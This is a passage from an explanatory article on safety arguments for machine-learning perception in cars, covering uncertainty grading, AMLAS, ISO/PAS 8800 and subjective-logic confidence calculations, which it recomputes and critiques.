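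The article's easier example is a 2021 safety argument by Burton and colleagues for a simple chassis-control function. They describe it as convincing because they could establish the relevant properties of the model and its environment with high certainty. Burton's slides place linear regression for "virtual sensors" at the easy end of the scale and deep networks for predicting pedestrians at the hard end. In a later position paper, *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML*, Burton and Herd (2023) also treat complexity as a matter of degree and ask what level of safety is achievable for a particular function.

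This result is discouraging for pedestrian recognition in city traffic, unless developers simplify the problem. Burton and Herd recommend restricting where and how a system operates at first, then lifting the restrictions as confidence grows. They describe the process as two loops.

In the inner loop, developers derive requirements, collect data, and train and test the model. They then analyse what caused the model's errors and whether those errors could violate a safety requirement. They use the results to improve the requirements, data and design. If the model still falls short, they renegotiate its requirements with the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who might add a second way to detect obstacles. The model goes into operation only after an evaluation confirms that the finished safety argument deserves enough confidence.

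The outer loop, called continuous assurance, begins with what the developers learn once the system is in operation. If a car is restricted to dry weather and its operation confirms their assumptions, they can consider allowing light rain, but they have to repeat the assurance process first. If the car encounters an unknown triggering condition, they may have to restrict its use further or withdraw it until they have a new argument. A model update that corrects one weakness must not make another property unacceptably worse.

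In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, an IKS team (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) tried part of the outer loop in simulation, using a detector for traffic cones at motorway roadworks. The detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in testing, a recall of 95.66%. During simulated drives, a monitor recorded a violation whenever the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. Every ten frames, the software updated the confidence in the claim about the detector's performance. Confidence fell immediately after violations and recovered slowly.

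The monitor could count missed cones because the simulator supplied the true position of every cone. A car on a real road has no such data, so it would need another way to detect its mistakes. The method also assumes that successive groups of ten frames are independent, although a cone hidden in one group will often still be hidden in the next. The team plans to relax this assumption.

### How the method compares

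*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* appeared as a "Hypothesis and Theory" article and contains no empirical trial. Burton and Herd used their judgement to grade the five entries in its analysis of pedestrian recognition, and they give no procedure that would lead two assessors to the same grade. Nobody compared arguments built with the method to arguments built without it. Burton and Herd suggest applying it to several use cases that differ in complexity. The method is a useful guide to which questions to ask, but there is no evidence yet of how reliably it finds the doubts that matter.

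In 2020, Aravantinos and Schlicht, writing from industry, took a narrower approach in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*. They point out that only a whole system can be safe, not a neural network alone, and they treat uncertainty estimation as a fault detector, like those engineers use for random hardware faults. Software normally fails in reproducible ways, but a deep network can give a different answer when a pedestrian in the image moves slightly, and its developers cannot predict when that will happen.

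In this approach, developers list specific faults, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a car, and set a threshold above which the uncertainty estimate signals a fault. They then measure diagnostic coverage, the share of faults the estimate catches. In the invented table of 1,000 images used earlier to explain RER, the classifier was uncertain about 35 of its 40 errors, so the coverage is 87.5%. Aravantinos and Schlicht consider this more promising than trying to verify what an uncertainty value such as 0.2 means.

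Burton also uses diagnostic coverage, with a separate target for each type of error. In the 2022 paper's example analysis of a pedestrian detector, diagnostic coverage is the metric for OOD detection, and RER and RAR are the metrics for unreliable confidence values. Burton warns that some errors, such as missed pedestrians, may have no effective safeguard in operation, so design and training would have to prevent them.

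Diagnostic coverage is easier to measure than the doubts in Burton and Herd's table, but measuring it does not remove them. If an estimator catches 95% of errors in clear weather and 50% in rain, its measured coverage depends on how much rain is in the test set, as the failure rate does.

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) gives developers more practical instructions. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template argument that developers complete with details and evidence from their project, and a problem at one stage can send them back to an earlier one. The worked example is a road-sign detector, which might confuse 30 mph and 60 mph signs. It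 might also read a sign correctly but misjudge its location, so that a car stops on a motorway for a sign that applies only to the exit.

Burton and Herd drew on an earlier version of AMLAS for their sample argument, and Hawkins worked on both AMLAS and the 2011 method for questioning assertions. Developers could use AMLAS to build an argument and Burton and Herd's scales to look for its weakest points. AMLAS has more documented use in practice, and Paterson and colleagues report applications in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace.

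### Standards and current practice

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, was published in December 2024 and extends ISO 26262 and SOTIF to AI components. It gives principles for building a safety argument for each project rather than detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because AI applications vary too much and the technology changes too quickly. Like Burton and Herd's article, it covers numerical targets alongside qualitative arguments, requirements for managing uncertainty, and regular re-evaluation of the argument in operation. Burton led the drafting, so the similarity does not independently confirm the method.

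The specification is already due for replacement. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and in March registered preliminary work on *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, a planned series of full international standards. Work began in June on two supporting technical reports, which the German standards body DIN lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

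Fraunhofer IKS now offers companies help with this work. Its service description, *Uncertainty Estimation for (High-Risk) AI Systems*, lists a workshop on sources of uncertainty, an analysis of the customer's system, and joint development of uncertainty models, monitors and safety arguments. The methods include Bayesian statistics, subjective logic, fuzzy logic and causal models. The institute calls its solutions "proven", but the description includes no case studies or measured results. The institute links the service to ISO/PAS 8800, SOTIF and the EU AI Act, and acknowledges that companies often do not know what counts as complying with the standards.

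## Putting numbers on confidence with subjective logic

Burton and Herd grade doubts with words such as "mild" and "severe", and their method has no rule for combining the grades into an overall verdict. A year later, Herd and Burton tried to express some of the same doubts as numbers using subjective logic, a calculus that evidential deep learning also draws on. The standard account of the calculus is *Subjective Logic* (2016) by Audun Jøsang of the University of Oslo.

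### Opinions from counts

A subjective opinion about a claim divides one unit of belief into three parts. Belief b supports the claim, disbelief d counts against it, and uncertainty u is the share that the evidence leaves open. From r successes and s failures, they are

b = r/(r + s + 2)

d = s/(r + s + 2)

u = 2/(r + s + 2)

The 2 controls how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty. With a larger number, the same reduction would take more evidence. An opinion also has a base rate a, which is the probability of the claim before any evidence and is usually 0.5 for a yes-or-no claim. The expected probability is b + a·u, so the base rate sets how much of the uncertainty is added to the belief.

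Each opinion matches a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is. With a base rate of 0.5, the curve's height at a success rate p is proportional to p^r·(1 − p)^s. Suppose one detector finds 9 of 10 signs and another finds 900 of 1,000. Both have a recall of 90%, but the uncertainty is 0.167 for the first detector and 0.002 for the second. The middle 95% of the curve runs from 59% to 98% for the first and from 88% to 92% for the second.

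This uncertainty reflects only the amount of evidence. A thousand photographs from one sunny afternoon give the same opinion as a thousand from a year of driving, so the calculation has to account for other doubts separately.

### The traffic-sign example

Herd and Burton's example is a motorway autopilot that must hand control back to the driver at roadworks. A network has to recognise the construction sign, and a missed sign could be dangerous. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer design, on the German traffic-sign dataset. The network recognised 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test set, a recall of 98%.

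With r = 470 and s = 10, the opinion is 0.975 belief, 0.021 disbelief and 0.004 uncertainty. Herd and Burton give 0.956 to 0.991 as the 95% interval of the matching Beta distribution, but that range contains 99% of the distribution. The correct 95% interval is about 0.962 to 0.989.

Next they bring in calibration, which they measure with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability f of an outcome and the actual result o, which is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not:

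BS = [(f₁ − o₁)² + … + (f_N − o_N)²]/N

A construction sign scored at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and one scored at 0.2 adds 0.64. A perfect Brier score is 0. For the 480 signs, Herd and Burton report a sum of 2.148 and a Brier score of 0.004. They turn this into an opinion on whether the network is well calibrated, in which disbelief is the sum divided by 482, uncertainty is 2/482, and belief is the rest.

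To combine this opinion with the one about recall, they use trust discounting. A tutorial by Jøsang, *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic* (2016), gives the example of a judge who weighs the testimony of witnesses. If the judge's opinion of a witness is (b_J, d_J, u_J) and the witness's opinion of a statement is (b_W, d_W, u_W), the judge ends up with

b = b_J·b_W

d = b_J·d_W

u = d_J + u_J + b_J·u_W

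A judge with 0.9 belief in the witness adopts nine tenths of the witness's belief and disbelief and counts the rest as uncertainty. Distrust also becomes uncertainty, because a witness's unreliability is not evidence that the testimony is false. In the traffic-sign example, the recall opinion is the testimony and the calibration opinion is the judge's trust in it.

Herd and Burton also give the wrong uncertainty for the calibration opinion, printing 0.0002 when 2/482 is about 0.004. They may have divided 2 by the size of the whole test set, more than 12,600 images, which would give 0.0002.

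| | Printed | Recalculated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall opinion | (0.975, 0.021, 0.004) | (0.975, 0.021, 0.004) |
| Its 95% interval | 0.956 to 0.991 | 0.962 to 0.989 |
| Calibration opinion | (0.995, 0.004, 0.0002) | (0.991, 0.004, 0.004) |
| Recall discounted by calibration | (0.971, 0.021, 0.01) | (0.967, 0.021, 0.013) |
| Lower end of its 95% interval | 94% | 94% |

The overly wide interval lowers the bound, and the missing uncertainty raises it by about as much. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, a Fraunhofer IKS magazine article about the same example, puts the bound at about 95%, which is what a true 95% interval gives for the printed opinion.

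The reported sum of squared errors, 2.148, is harder to explain, because the ten misses alone should add at least 2.5. If the network picks the label with the highest score, it can miss a construction sign only when it gives the correct label a score of 0.5 or less, so each miss adds at least 0.25. If it gave the correct label a score near 0 in all ten cases, the misses would add about 10, and the bound would fall to about 91%.

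Finally, Herd and Burton discount the result by dataset coverage. Developers list the conditions in which the car will drive, such as time of day, rain, fog and the state of the road, and check what share of their combinations the dataset contains. Herd and Burton did not measure this share, but calculated the lower bound for different values of it. The bound stays at 94% while coverage is at least 99.9%, but drops to 91% at 99% coverage and to 70% at 90%. With the two slips corrected, the last figure is about 77%. They advise assuming a recall of at most 94%, a figure that depends on almost complete coverage.

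### What the discount measures

Herd and Burton justify the calibration step by arguing that poor calibration may cause misclassifications and so bias the counts used to calculate recall. But those counts depend only on which label gets the highest score. If all the logits were halved, the network would still find 470 of 480 signs, yet its Brier score would change, and so would the calculated bound on its recall. The discount is therefore a rule about how much to trust a measurement rather than a statistical fact about how many signs the network will miss.

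The size of the discount is also hard to justify. After the calibration step, the corrected opinion is as uncertain as one based on a test of about 155 signs, although the network was tested on 480. Even a perfect Brier score would reduce the effective number of signs to about 240, because the score comes from a limited sample.

The Brier score, as Herd and Burton use it, is also not a good measure of calibration. They calculate it only on images that show a construction sign, so a network that answered "construction sign" with full confidence for every image would get a perfect score. The ten missed signs also count twice, once as failures in the recall opinion and again as large squared errors in the calibration opinion.

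Coverage is a better reason for caution, since a network may well miss more signs in conditions that the dataset leaves out. But the formula doesn't account for whether the missing combinations are common or rare, or whether they make signs harder to recognise. Herd and Burton describe the result as a measure of "subjective trust" and say that empirical work has to show how well it captures the actual statistical uncertainty. One test would be to calculate the bound for many networks and check how often their recall on new roads falls below it.

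### Deducing safety from three opinions

*A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) applies subjective logic to the safety contract, in which assumptions about the surroundings imply guarantees about the output. The top claim, that the system meets its safety requirements, depends on opinions about three things: whether the assumptions hold, whether the system is safe if they do, and whether it is safe if they don't. The third opinion covers circumstances the developers did not foresee, including unknown triggering conditions.

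Herd, Zacchi and Burton return to construction signs, this time with 500 found and 10 missed. They assume that the camera works normally and that the weather stays within the specification. They have no measurements to support these assumptions, so they start from the judgement "very likely true with high confidence" and convert it into numbers using Jøsang's grid of possible opinions. The result has as much weight as about 25 observations, 23 or 24 of them successes. For the case where the assumptions fail, they suppose that nobody yet knows whether the car can detect the problem and switch the function off, so they enter total uncertainty.

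| Claim | Belief, disbelief, uncertainty | Expected value | Lower end of 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assumptions hold | 0.874, 0.051, 0.075 | 91.1% | 78% |
| The system is safe if they hold | 0.977, 0.02, 0.004 | 97.9% | 96.4% |
| The system is safe if they fail | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 2.5% |
| The system meets its requirements | 0.89, 0.018, 0.092 | 98% | 89.6% |

The paper presents its deduction operator as a translation of the law of total probability, which weights each case by how likely it is. But the expected values in the table give

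0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 = 0.936

This is about 94%, not 98%. The difference comes from the base rate. Jøsang's tutorial calculates the base rate of a conclusion y from that of its premise x:

a(y) = a(x)·P(y if x) + a(not x)·P(y if not x)

Here a(x) is 0.5. With no evidence about the case in which the assumptions fail, P(y if not x) is simply the base rate a(y), so a(y) appears on both sides. The equation becomes

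a(y) = 0.5 × [0.977 + 0.004·a(y)] + 0.5·a(y)

Its solution is 0.4885/0.498, or about 0.98. With this base rate, the final opinion has an expected value of 0.89 + 0.98 × 0.092, or 98%, and a lower bound of 89.6%. Both match the figures published by Herd, Zacchi and Burton, who do not discuss this step. A base rate of 0.5 would give 94% and about 80%.

Nobody knows what the car will do when mud covers the camera, so the calculation uses the success rate for a clean camera instead. The expected value would stay at 98% even if the developers thought the camera would probably fail. The uncertainty would grow and the lower bound would fall, but anyone reading the safety argument who looked only at the expected value would miss the problem.

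Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) recommend a more cautious approach in a later IKS paper, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. When developers have little data on what happens if a premise fails, the paper advises them to start from high disbelief instead of ignorance. In the traffic-sign example, complete disbelief would lower the expected value to about 89%.

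### From one deduction to a whole argument

The 2026 paper extends the calculation to every link in a safety argument. Opinions about the supporting claims combine like a logical "and" if the conclusion needs all of them, and like an "or" if any one is enough. Independent pieces of evidence for the same claim reduce its uncertainty. Each step also needs two opinions about the reasoning, one on how far the conclusion follows if the support is true and one on how far it holds if the support is false.

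In the paper's small invented argument, each step has 0.95 belief and 0.05 uncertainty when its support is true. With full belief in all three pieces of evidence, the top claim gets 0.86 belief and 0.14 uncertainty. With more realistic evidence, belief falls to 0.74, with 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. A long chain of individually good steps can therefore leave considerable doubt, which an engineer reading the argument one step at a time might not notice.

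Herd, Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that several of the operators assume independent evidence, which arguments often lack when several metrics come from one dataset or model. Larger arguments also need many more opinions about individual steps, and experts have to supply these where there is no data. The paper cites a study in which practitioners objected mainly to the extra effort and the lack of guidance.

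In the traffic-cone simulation by Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, simply adding ten new frames, nine good and one bad, to the detector's 2,334 successes and 106 failures in testing would lower belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9555. The team wanted a violation to have an immediate effect, so it used an operator from its 2025 paper on defeaters (explicit doubts that challenge part of an argument) that moves belief directly into disbelief. The team calls this update explicitly non-Bayesian. The update suits an alarm, but the resulting belief is no longer an estimate of how often the detector works.

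*CUBICS* (2026) uses deduction over variables with more than two possible states to estimate how well a component performs in a particular situation. This could address part of the coverage problem by giving, for example, a detector's recall in rain rather than only its average recall over all weather.

### Criticism of numerical confidence

In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments, including one that used Jøsang's opinions. Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the study in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024). Graydon and Holloway altered each proposal's own examples and found that every method could produce implausible results. They concluded that such methods "require further validation" before they help decide whether a critical system may enter service (quoted in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety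 cases*, 2025).

The 2024 deduction was not among those examples, but it fails a similar test. Lowering the belief that the camera works should lower the expected safety of the system, but it doesn't when there is total ignorance about the case where the camera doesn't work.

Herd, Zacchi and Burton accept much of the criticism. They agree that no formalism can guarantee the confidence it calculates, and that developers have to understand the hidden implications of the evidence they choose. They respond by identifying doubts about the evidence and including them in the argument, as the discounting method does. This makes some doubts visible, but it doesn't show that the rule for converting them into numbers is valid.

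Some researchers measure confidence by counting resolved doubts, called defeaters, instead of using probabilities. If developers have resolved three of five recorded defeaters, their confidence is "3 out of 5". *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) warns against reading this as a 60% probability, since the count does not define how much each resolved defeater adds to confidence.

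Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods in the 2017 study failed because they combined two tasks, checking whether an argument is sound and measuring how strong it is. Their own approach, which they introduced in the manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020), separates the two. Reviewers first check that each conclusion follows logically from the claims below it and that no known doubt could change the decision. They calculate a probability only if the argument passes. They also search for defeaters and assess the risk from any doubts that remain.

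Assurance 2.0 separates a measurement, such as "the network found 470 of 480 signs in the test", from the useful claim it supports, such as "the network will find enough signs on the road". The developers have to justify the step between them. If the step is weak, trust discounting would reduce the belief in the recall figure, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby would require the developers to repair the step or show that the remaining risk is negligible or manageable. Total ignorance about a muddy camera would likewise stop the argument at the logical check, and nobody would calculate an overall probability.

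Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how much the evidence changed the reviewers' minds, because a high probability may only reflect what the reviewers already believed. One measure, from the economist John Maynard Keynes, divides the probability of a claim given the evidence by its probability beforehand, then takes the logarithm. If a reviewer moves from 0.5 to 0.9, the result is 0.26 (using base 10), which Bloomfield and Rushby consider "rather lukewarm".

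The 2024 paper on Assurance 2.0 proposed multiplying the probabilities of supporting claims or, more cautiously, adding up the doubts. For two claims at 95% and 90%, these methods give 85.5% and 85%. Deleting the weaker claim would raise the result to 95% but leave a gap in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that such an argument would fail the logical check until someone repaired it. They also say the absolute values have little significance and the numbers are useful mainly for comparing arguments about the same system. In August 2025 they added a note that they no longer recommend either calculation for general use because they had developed more precise methods. In the paper, they say they still intended to try Graydon and Holloway's examples.

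Their approach may be harder to apply to a perception network than to the systems they mainly have in mind, such as aircraft flight controls and nuclear power plants. It requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, and developers often can't explain why a large network gives a particular answer.
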